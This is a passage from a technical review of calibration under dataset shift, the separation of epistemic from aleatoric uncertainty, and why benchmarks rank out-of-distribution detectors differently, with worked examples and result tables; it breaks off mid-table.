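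Small differences in ECE can be misleading because the estimate is biased, and the bias depends on accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated network has only four predictions in each bin, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.19 when each prediction has a 50% probability of being right, and 0.13 when each has a 90% probability. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration.

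Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas the networks Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). The newer networks' ECE fell as image corruption increased.

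A network's ECE can fall under corruption even if its confidence doesn't respond to the corruption, so a lower ECE isn't enough to show robustness. Suppose a network's confidence is always 75% and its accuracy on clean images is 85%, giving an ECE of 0.10. If blurring lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence doesn't change, the ECE falls to zero. Hekler and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the falling ECE, saying that confidence rose relative to accuracy and offset the initial underconfidence. When they retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions, the pattern disappeared and calibration got worse with corruption in every design.

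Temperature scaling is riskier when a model is underconfident, because the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence in every prediction. At the highest level of corruption, scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.034. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes the same problem in chest X-rays. Temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82, fitted on one dataset, had mixed effects on ECE in another and consistently raised the confidence of wrong predictions.

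In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and camera locations, instead of artificial corruptions. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of the fine-tuned networks were the best calibrated. For single networks, adding some unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to fit the temperature also improved calibration under shift. This often made calibration worse on familiar images, as we would expect, since a single temperature can't lower confidence on the shifted images alone. The improvement came from lower confidence overall, and the networks got no better at identifying unfamiliar images.

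Temperature scaling does carry over to shifted data in at least one case. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 versions of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text, without fine-tuning them. Before scaling, some were worse calibrated than standard networks. A temperature fitted on ImageNet improved their calibration on shifted datasets as well, and the CLIP models were then better calibrated than the others.

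### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images in words can express confidence in two ways, through the number they state and through the probabilities they assign to the words of the answer. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested stated confidence in three such models and found that it became less reliable as image corruption increased, usually because the models were overconfident. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), four models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly under normal conditions. With blurred images and distracting documents, their accuracy fell to between 41.3% and 59.9%, and their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.156 to 0.303.

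*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) degraded photographs of food in six ways. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, fell from 99% to 22% on very dark images, but its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. Its word probabilities also barely changed on the dark images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs raised the expected calibration error on the dark ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

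The two measures differed more under strong glare, where accuracy was 87%. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for word probabilities. Each condition had only about 100 questions, so these two figures are based on about 13 errors. All the models in the two 2026 studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

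### Why calibration does not carry over by default

Calibration is an average over a particular mix of inputs. Suppose a network is 90% confident in every prediction. Daytime photographs make up five sixths of its test set, and it gets 96% of them right. The rest are night photographs, and it gets 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated on the test set. If night photographs make up half of the inputs after deployment, its accuracy falls to 78% while its confidence stays at 90%. The correct label for each photograph is the same as before, so this is pure covariate shift. A network with 96% confidence on daytime photographs and 60% on night photographs would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two.

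We can correct for the new mix if we know how much more common each input has become. Write $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ for the density ratio. As *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows for calibration losses, the loss $\ell$ on the new data equals a weighted loss on the old data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)]$$

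In the example, the weight is 0.6 for daytime photographs and 3 for night ones. The weighted accuracy on the old test set is $\tfrac{5}{6}(0.6)(0.96) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3)(0.60) = 0.78$, which equals the accuracy on the new data even though we used no labels from it. A developer can then choose the temperature that minimises the weighted loss.

The correction requires that the label probabilities for a given input stay the same and that the old data cover every kind of new input. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, treats these as separate hypotheses to check. The density ratio is also usually unknown. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimates it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An ideal OOD detector computes the same ratio, so a good detector could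 help correct calibration even if it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

Large weights are a further problem because they leave few useful calibration examples. If one in 1,000 calibration photographs shows a night scene but every new input does, each night photograph gets a weight of 1,000, and a calibration set of 1,000 photographs contains about one useful example. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that the usual assumption of bounded weights may fail. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) makes the weights less extreme by pooling calibration data from several sources. But weighting can't help if the calibration set has no night photographs. For the same reason, it usually can't help with heavily corrupted images when the calibration data are clean.

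One could also assume that the shift has a simple form. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) considers a two-class model with logit $t$ and supposes that the true probability after the shift is $s(\kappa t)$, where $s$ is the logistic function. The temperature $1/\kappa$ restores calibration completely if $\kappa$ is the same for every input, but no single temperature can if $\kappa$ varies between inputs. Even when $\kappa$ is constant, someone has to find it, and the obvious way is to collect labels from the new distribution.

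Access to those labels can greatly reduce calibration error. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) compares recent methods for covariate shift on handwritten digits. For one small network tested on MNIST, the best method reduced a class-by-class calibration error from 5.41% to 1.66%, while an oracle with access to the missing labels reached 0.16%.

### Calibrated but uninformative

CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a predictor that gives every class a probability of 10% for every image has 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, and its ECE is zero. Corrupting the images doesn't change this, since the classes remain equally common. Judged by ECE alone, this predictor would beat every method in the 2019 comparison at every level of corruption. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that, in general, a predictor that always predicts the average label is perfectly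 calibrated, as is the best possible predictor.

Proper scoring rules avoid this fault because they also depend on how well the predictions distinguish one input from another. On CIFAR-10, the constant predictor has a Brier score of 0.90 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, both far worse than a good classifier's. On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network tested by Ovadia and colleagues had a negative log-likelihood of at least 2.36, so its probabilities were worse by this measure than giving every class 10%. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less heavily, and the same network's upper quartile was 0.75, which is better than the constant predictor's 0.90.

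On corrupted ImageNet images, Monte Carlo dropout had a much lower median ECE than the ordinary network (0.043 against 0.102) but a slightly worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). Its confidence was better calibrated, but its predictions were less informative. Some recent evaluations avoid relying on ECE alone. *CalArena* (2026) ranks calibration methods by proper scores, and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) reports the ECE and Brier score of a constant prediction alongside those of real methods.

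### The epistemic share

A proper score still doesn't reveal how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Take a yes-or-no question with the outcome $Y$ equal to 1 or 0. Let $S$ be the stated probability of "yes", $C$ the actual frequency of "yes" among all inputs that receive the same $S$, and $Q$ the true probability for the particular input. The squared error then splits into three parts, a special case of a result in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026):

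$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

*Grouping loss* arises when a model gives the same probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ, as with the day and night photographs. Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error, but it leaves grouping loss unchanged because inputs with equal scores keep equal scores. *Beyond calibration* (2022) developed a way to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss and found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially under shift.

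*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates the problem with coins. A calibrated predictor might give heads a probability of 50% because it has identified a fair coin, or because it can't distinguish between coins with opposite biases. In the extreme case, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails:

| Coins | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
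| All fair | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half always heads, half always tails | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the inputs reveal which coin is which, the uncertainty in the second row is entirely epistemic. A predictor that learned to tell the coins apart would reduce its score to zero, so the scoring rule rewards learning. But the current predictor scores 0.25 in both rows, so we can't tell from the score whether there is anything left to learn.

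Ensembles have a similar problem because the ECE, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score use only the averaged prediction. Two networks that predict opposite classes with equal confidence therefore get the same scores as two that both give each class 50%, although mutual information distinguishes these cases. Scoring epistemic uncertainty directly is not a simple alternative, given the proofs by Bengs and colleagues about losses for it. Higher-order calibration tries to test the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by using more than one label per input.

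Calibration under shift is still a useful check on total uncertainty. If a network remains accurate and calibrated on mildly corrupted images, and its confidence falls by about as much as its accuracy on worse ones, its total uncertainty is responding to the corruption by about the right amount. But corruption can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Severe blur raises aleatoric uncertainty because it destroys information that no amount of training can restore. It also raises epistemic uncertainty because the images are unlike any in the training set, which training on blurred images would fix. Suppose such training raises accuracy on blurred images from 60% to 80%. Much of the original network's uncertainty about them was then epistemic, but an estimate that labelled all of it aleatoric would have passed the calibration test equally well.

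## Can epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty be separated, and can the separation be tested?

Calibration scores don't show whether a network's uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, but the difference affects what to do next. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues point out that a person can probably name an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network. If the object is hidden, taking another picture is better than asking a person, who won't be able to help. A system can make this choice only if its epistemic estimate responds to unfamiliarity and not to missing information. Researchers can test this without an OOD dataset, but they disagree about what the two kinds of uncertainty are.

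### A distinction relative to a set-up

Adding a feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into uncertainty that data can remove, as in the example of the two overlapping classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more features is harder to fit. Suppose we can estimate the risk of a disease fairly precisely from 100 patients over 60. If we also record a gene with 20 variants, we have only about five patients per variant. The gene may explain who falls ill, which lowers the aleatoric uncertainty, but five patients are too few to estimate the risk for each variant precisely, so the epistemic uncertainty rises. The model family matters too, since a restrictive family leaves fewer plausible models whose predictions can differ.

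Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that each kind of uncertainty has a definite meaning, but only relative to a fixed set of inputs, possible outcomes, model family and data distribution. This is a good reply to the charge that the split is arbitrary, but it assumes that the set-up doesn't change. If someone may swap the coin between tosses, or if a toss can suddenly have a third outcome, past tosses no longer limit the uncertainty about the next one. The same problem arises when a CIFAR-10 network is shown a house number, because the correct label isn't among the possible outcomes.

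In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use the two terms for at least seven quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the amount by which unlimited further data would reduce predictive entropy, the entropy of the model's parameters, or mutual information. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the entropy left after unlimited data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, or the current expected entropy.

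Mutual information can differ greatly from the amount by which more data actually reduces predictive entropy. Suppose a learner considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely for a coin. Its predictive entropy is 1 bit, its expected entropy is 0.72 bits and its mutual information is 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses will reduce the predictive entropy by 0 bits if the coin is fair and by 1 bit if it always lands heads. Mutual information is the average reduction over all the coins the learner considers possible, so it can be a poor forecast for the actual coin. In simulations with exact Bayesian inference, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this forecast could be poor with few data and improved as the data grew.

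They propose starting from a decision and its loss instead. Uncertainty is then the loss the learner expects from its best action, which is entropy for logarithmic loss and variance for squared error. The reducible part is how much further data would lower this expected loss on average, which depends on the data and the learning method, so both must be specified. For example, a network would learn little about house numbers from more CIFAR-10 photographs but a lot from labelled house numbers, so the same house-number image can have a small or a large reducible uncertainty. OOD benchmarks leave this choice unstated. The title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) indicates that even equating "epistemic" with "reducible" is still disputed.

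### Is mutual information a measure of ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy formula but argue that mutual information lacks properties a measure of ignorance should have. Such a measure should be largest when the learner knows nothing, and it should not change when a belief shifts without becoming wider or narrower. Mutual information violates both conditions for the following beliefs about a coin. The beliefs in the last two rows are equally wide.

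| Believed chance of heads | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.96 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Anything from 0 to 0.4 | 0.65 bits | 0.07 bits |

The first belief is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, yet most of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The second belief rules out every coin that can land both ways, so it reflects more knowledge, but its mutual information is the highest possible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

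Whether this is a defect depends on what the number is for. Mutual information equals the expected regret under the logarithmic loss, and finding out the coin's bias would reduce the first learner's expected loss by only 0.28 bits per toss, because most of the coins it considers possible would remain unpredictable. That figure is useful for deciding whether to collect more tosses, but measuring how little the learner has established about the coin requires a different one.

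The objection to adding the two terms is harder to answer. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If they share a scale and the total is their sum, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even for a fair coin. Similarly, in image classification with ten classes, predictive entropy (the total) cannot exceed 3.32 bits, so if the expected entropy (the aleatoric term) is 3 bits, the mutual information (the epistemic term) can be at most 0.32 bits. An image that is both badly blurred and unlike the training data therefore cannot score high on both terms.

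Many critics of the formula keep the distinction and look for better measures. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who all worked on the critique by Wimmer and colleagues, wrote *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), which derives a family of measures from losses that reward true probabilities. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measure uncertainty for each class separately.

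### Nineteen methods on thirteen tasks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether existing estimates separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice. It evaluated 19 methods on 13 tasks, with all of them run on CIFAR-10 and 18 also run on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

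The epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between them was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, where 1 means an identical order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A system that passed images with high epistemic uncertainty to a person and retook those with high aleatoric uncertainty would mostly choose the same images for both.

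No method was best at everything, as the ImageNet results show:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting mildly corrupted images | Mahalanobis best; Deep Deterministic Uncertainty worst, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| Matching disagreement between human labellers | Almost all methods had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Predicting which answers are wrong | Evidential methods best, but their classifiers were less accurate |
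| Abstaining on uncertain images | Almost all methods close together |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling did well |

Mucsányi and colleagues used the first task to test epistemic uncertainty and the second to test aleatoric uncertainty. The Mahalanobis method performed best on the first task after training on corruptions of the same severity, but its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. Mutual information and similar measures of disagreement were often not the best way to turn a method's distribution into an OOD score. The first task doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, though, because corruption also raises aleatoric uncertainty.

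Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining separate methods. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with human disagreement, and its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. However, random numbers would also be uncorrelated with both, so showing that the score measures what the network has failed to learn still requires evidence other than OOD detection.

De Jong and colleagues reject the correlation as a test. If ambiguous images are also the ones a network knows least about, then accurate estimates of the two uncertainties have to be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues agree that this is true of ImageNet, because its ambiguous images are rarer, but they estimate that it accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They obtained that limit by comparing human disagreement with the networks' own epistemic estimates, so it is unreliable if those estimates are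 poor. We can settle the matter only by changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues test the separation with two experiments. In the first, they train networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the data grow, and aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. In the second, they keep the images and replace a growing share of the training labels at random. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise while epistemic uncertainty stays roughly constant.

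Both halves of each prediction matter. Total uncertainty falls with more data and rises with noisier labels, so it would pass a test that checked only whether each estimate responds to its own cause. De Jong and colleagues therefore also check that it doesn't respond to the other cause. They use the fall in accuracy as a stand-in for the true uncertainty and combine four correlations into one error:

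$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, $U_a$ and $U_e$ are the uncertainties that the experiments change, and $\rho$ is a correlation. The results for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet were:

| Source of error (0 is ideal) | Entropy formula | Variance-based formula |
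|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate fails to follow label noise | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Epistemic estimate fails to follow data size | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Aleatoric estimate follows data size | 0.947 | 0.953 |
| Epistemic estimate follows label noise | 0.015 | 0.635 |
| Average (UDE) | 0.248 | 0.407 |

Mutual information behaved as an epistemic estimate should in both experiments. Expected entropy failed as an aleatoric estimate because it changed almost as much with the amount of data as with label noise. These results are more favorable to epistemic estimates than the high correlations suggested, though they come from one ensemble.

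The aleatoric failure also appears on CIFAR-10, but its direction varies. De Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate rose with more data, while Wimmer and colleagues found that it fell. Training length may explain the difference, since De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when the dataset was small. Networks that fit a few images closely tend to be overconfident, which makes the expected entropy too low, while undertrained networks spread out their probabilities, which makes the expected entropy too high.

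The second experiment assumes that label noise leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged, which is questionable. Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat. After 100 tosses, the standard error of the estimated chance of heads is 5 percentage points for a fair coin but only 2.2 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Epistemic uncertainty measured by variance is therefore higher for the fair coin, whose outcomes are noisier. Under logarithmic loss, however, the expected regret is about 0.007 bits for both coins. A variance-based estimate could therefore score worse in this experiment because it correctly rises with label noise, which may account for part of the 0.635 in the table.

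These experiments also compare averages over a test set. A score equal to one divided by the number of training examples, the same for every image, would fall as the data grew and would not react to label noise, but it would be useless for choosing between images. OOD benchmarks have the opposite weakness because they compare images but use a single trained network.

Ambiguous images help test the separation because they should raise only the aleatoric estimate. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. The deep ensemble's estimates changed roughly as expected, but with a Laplace approximation most of the added uncertainty was epistemic. On irregular polygons, which belong to neither class, almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation, while both estimates rose with the ensemble.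 A test with polygons alone would therefore favour the Laplace approximation, even though it also gave ambiguous shapes high epistemic uncertainty.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tests the same ability by using uncertainty scores to choose which digits to label from about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network learns little from the label of an ambiguous digit. Choosing by ensemble mutual information or by the density of an image's features avoided the ambiguous digits, while choosing by the entropy of the prediction produced worse classifiers, even with an ensemble. The paper therefore treats feature density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) does the same for networks that label every pixel. However, feature density will avoid ambiguous digits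 if they are common enough to have high density, so the result doesn't show that it would also identify a common kind of image that the network hasn't yet learned to classify.

### Collapse in large models

An epistemic estimate can also change without any new data. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* found that the epistemic uncertainty of large Bayesian networks can nearly vanish even with little training data, when it should be highest. The paper leaves the cause open, but *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that a wide network may behave like an average of many smaller networks, and such averages disagree with each other less than the smaller networks do.

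An ensemble of four networks, two that predict (0.9, 0.1) and two that predict (0.1, 0.9), has a mutual information of 0.53 bits. If we pair each network with one of the opposite kind and treat each pair's average as a single model, both models predict (0.5, 0.5) and the mutual information is zero. The networks, their training data and their overall prediction have not changed, but the whole bit of predictive entropy now counts as aleatoric. Grouping networks at random usually has a milder effect. If independent networks have a variance of 0.04 between their predictions, averages of ten have a variance of 0.004.

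The paper shows the effect in a regression with four training points, where networks in larger groups disagreed less on inputs between those points. It reports similar patterns in single wide networks. The effect also occurs in ensembles of random forests, which don't learn features, so feature collapse can't be the whole explanation.

Pretraining may have a similar effect. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10. Their epistemic estimates were very small, and both estimates strongly followed the wrong cause, with errors above 0.9. Starting from the same weights plausibly makes the networks disagree less. Pretraining on a million other photographs may also have reduced their actual epistemic uncertainty, but this would not explain why the epistemic estimate responded so strongly to label noise. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained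 networks on ImageNet, so their high correlations may partly reflect the pretraining.

### Why ordinary labels cannot teach it

Evidential networks output a distribution $Q$ over the possible label probabilities, which should be wide when epistemic uncertainty is high and narrow when it is low. Bengs and colleagues argue that the usual losses don't reward this, and their argument is easiest to follow with the example of a coin.

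Let $\theta$ be the chance of heads and $y$ the outcome, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A common loss averages the squared error over $Q$. If $Q$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2 + v$$

The variance can only add to the loss, so training pushes it to zero and pushes the mean to the observed share of heads. A learner trained on three heads in four tosses predicts 0.75 with complete certainty, and so does one trained on 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses. The same argument applies to every convex loss, including the logarithmic loss.

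Developers counter this by penalizing narrow distributions with strength $\lambda$, but then $\lambda$ largely determines the uncertainty, as in the formula by Shen and colleagues. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the reported $Q$ on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. The entropy was 0 with $\lambda = 0.00001$, 4.9 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8.2 with $\lambda = 10$. They also proved that too weak a penalty gives complete certainty at every sample size, and too strong a penalty prevents the learner from becoming certain even with unlimited data.

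A suitable width for $Q$ depends on how many tosses there have been so far, but the loss for a single toss doesn't include that number. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning at this level must be Bayesian and needs a prior. Their proofs don't apply to ensembles or posteriors, which get their spread from several models rather than from a loss on the spread.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) construct a *reference distribution* to compare with the reported uncertainty. They draw many training sets of the same size from the same source, train an ordinary network on each, and record how much the predictions for an input vary. This variation shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

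The experiment used a task with one input feature and a known probability for each label. The reference came from 100 ordinary networks trained on separate samples. Evidential networks trained without a penalty gave far narrower bands than the reference. A penalty widened the bands, but they still differed from the reference, especially where there were no training data. A second kind of loss scores only the average of $Q$. A $Q$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a $Q$ concentrated at 0.5 both predict 50%, so they have the same loss, and repeated training runs on the same data produced very different uncertainties.

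Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference distribution isn't a complete ground truth. It depends on the network design and the training procedure, and it measures how much the trained models' predictions vary, but not the error they share. A learner that always answered 50% would have a reference distribution with no spread, however wrong it was. Computing the reference distribution also requires fresh training sets, which in practice limits the comparison to simulations.

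Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential networks can still do well on OOD benchmarks because detection needs only relative scores. Some practitioners accept the criticism and use the method anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic and uses a penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse. Using the method this way is reasonable if developers check the scores in their application, but it means no longer claiming that the size of the uncertainty is meaningful in itself.

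### Two labels for the same image

More than one label per input makes the split partly observable. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a network that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. As with the fair and one-sided coins, either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. Single labels look the same in both cases, but independent labels from two doctors look different:

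| Labels from two doctors | Every scan ambiguous | Every scan clear |
|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

Mixed cases can also be measured, using the chance that two independent labels for an input differ. This chance is $1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$, where $p(y)$ is the true probability of label $y$. Abe and colleagues used the same measure of uncertainty for ensembles. If the network predicts 50% for a set of scans, the total uncertainty is 0.5. If the doctors disagree on 30% of those scans, the average aleatoric part is 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 comes from differences between scans that the network treats alike.

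Ahdritz and colleagues generalise this to *higher-order calibration*. Let the network predict a distribution $\pi$ over label probabilities, and let $[x]$ be all the inputs that receive the same $\pi$ as $x$. The network is higher-order calibrated if $\pi$ matches the actual distribution of the true label probabilities $p^*$ within $[x]$. For the first case in the table, $\pi$ should be concentrated at 50%, and for the second it should be split equally between 0% and 100%. They then prove that

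$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi}\big[H[p]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x'\in[x]}\big[H[p^*(x')]\big]$$

The left side is the expected entropy that the network reports, and the right side is the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs in the group. The mutual information likewise equals the average divergence of the true label probabilities from the group's mean. The guarantee holds without assumptions about how the data arise, and it can be used to evaluate ensembles, Bayesian networks, and networks trained for the purpose.

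With $k$ labels per input, researchers can check an approximate version, whose gap from the full one shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$. Two labels per input are enough for the disagreement-based measure, but the entropy-based measure requires more. One of the correction procedures requires a number of examples that grows with the number of classes raised to the power $k$. With five labels per input, that power is 32 for two classes and 100,000 for ten.

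*Experts Don't Cheat* introduced the two-label version by training models to predict pairs of answers. In the X-ray example, such a model's forecast should stay at 50% after it sees the first doctor's label if every scan is ambiguous, and should move to 0% or 100% if every scan is clear. The size of the move measures how much the model had failed to learn.

The result depends on what the two labellers know. If both doctors have read the patient's file, they may agree about a scan that is ambiguous by itself. The method would then count the network's uncertainty as epistemic, although no number of further scans could remove it. *Experts Don't Cheat* uses this effect deliberately in a navigation task, where both expert decisions depend on a location hidden from the model, to show how much the missing information matters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that the boundary between epistemic and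 aleatoric uncertainty depends on which features are available, and in this method the choice of labellers determines that boundary.

Higher-order calibration is also a property of groups of inputs. A network that gave every scan the same $\pi$ could be perfectly calibrated without identifying which scans are difficult. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so they can't be labelled twice. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the distribution the labels came from, so repeated labelling can test a CIFAR-10 network's uncertainty about blurry cats but not about house numbers, which CIFAR-10 doesn't include.

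## Why do benchmarks rank uncertainty methods differently?

Mucsányi and colleagues found that no method was best at every uncertainty task, but rankings also change within OOD detection. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of datasets. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, using the same network design and training procedure throughout, and tuned nothing on OOD images. The Mahalanobis method had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when the networks were trained on a tenth of the data.

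Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the Mahalanobis method's covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. Their alternative needs no such matrix because it averages the squared distances from an image's features to those of stored images in each class. It performed worse than the Mahalanobis method on 12 pairs with the full data but better on 10 with the reduced data.

Some of the ranking was fairly stable. With the full data, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method each beat the top class probability on 14 pairs. But a researcher who tested on only one or two pairs could have found the opposite.

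### How much the order changes

*OpenOOD v1.5* covers larger datasets and many more methods. The table gives the average AUROC of four detectors on the benchmark's near and far OOD sets. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
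| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the four on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The ImageNet network was deeper than the CIFAR-10 one, so the data aren't the only difference. But the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 networks were both ResNet-18s, and ASH still did better against the nearest-neighbour detector on ImageNet-200. On near sets, it was 0.15 behind that detector with CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead with ImageNet-200.

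The order also depends on whether the OOD sets are near or far. On ImageNet-200, the top class probability is the best of the four on near sets and the worst on far ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors. This guarantees lower scores on the near sets, but it doesn't guarantee that the methods will rank differently there.

Averaging scores across OOD sets hides further reversals in ranking. *RankOOD* (2025) reports separate scores on each far-OOD set for models trained on CIFAR-100. ODIN beat the top class probability on MNIST digits (0.838 against 0.761) but lost to it on SVHN house numbers (0.745 against 0.784). A version of the Mahalanobis method that combines several layers scored 0.982 on MNIST, 0.538 on SVHN and 0.423 on photographs of places. The choice of OOD sets can therefore determine which method looks best,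 and *OpenOOD v1.5* found no consistent choice across more than 100 recent papers.

### One set of scores, two winners

Two tests can also rank methods differently because they measure different things. Suppose methods A and B use the same classifier and give uncertainty scores to the same seven images. Five of the images are in-distribution, and the classifier gets two of those five wrong.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Score from A | Score from B |
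|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution 1 | Right | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| In-distribution 2 | Right | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| In-distribution 3 | Right | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| In-distribution 4 | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.8 |
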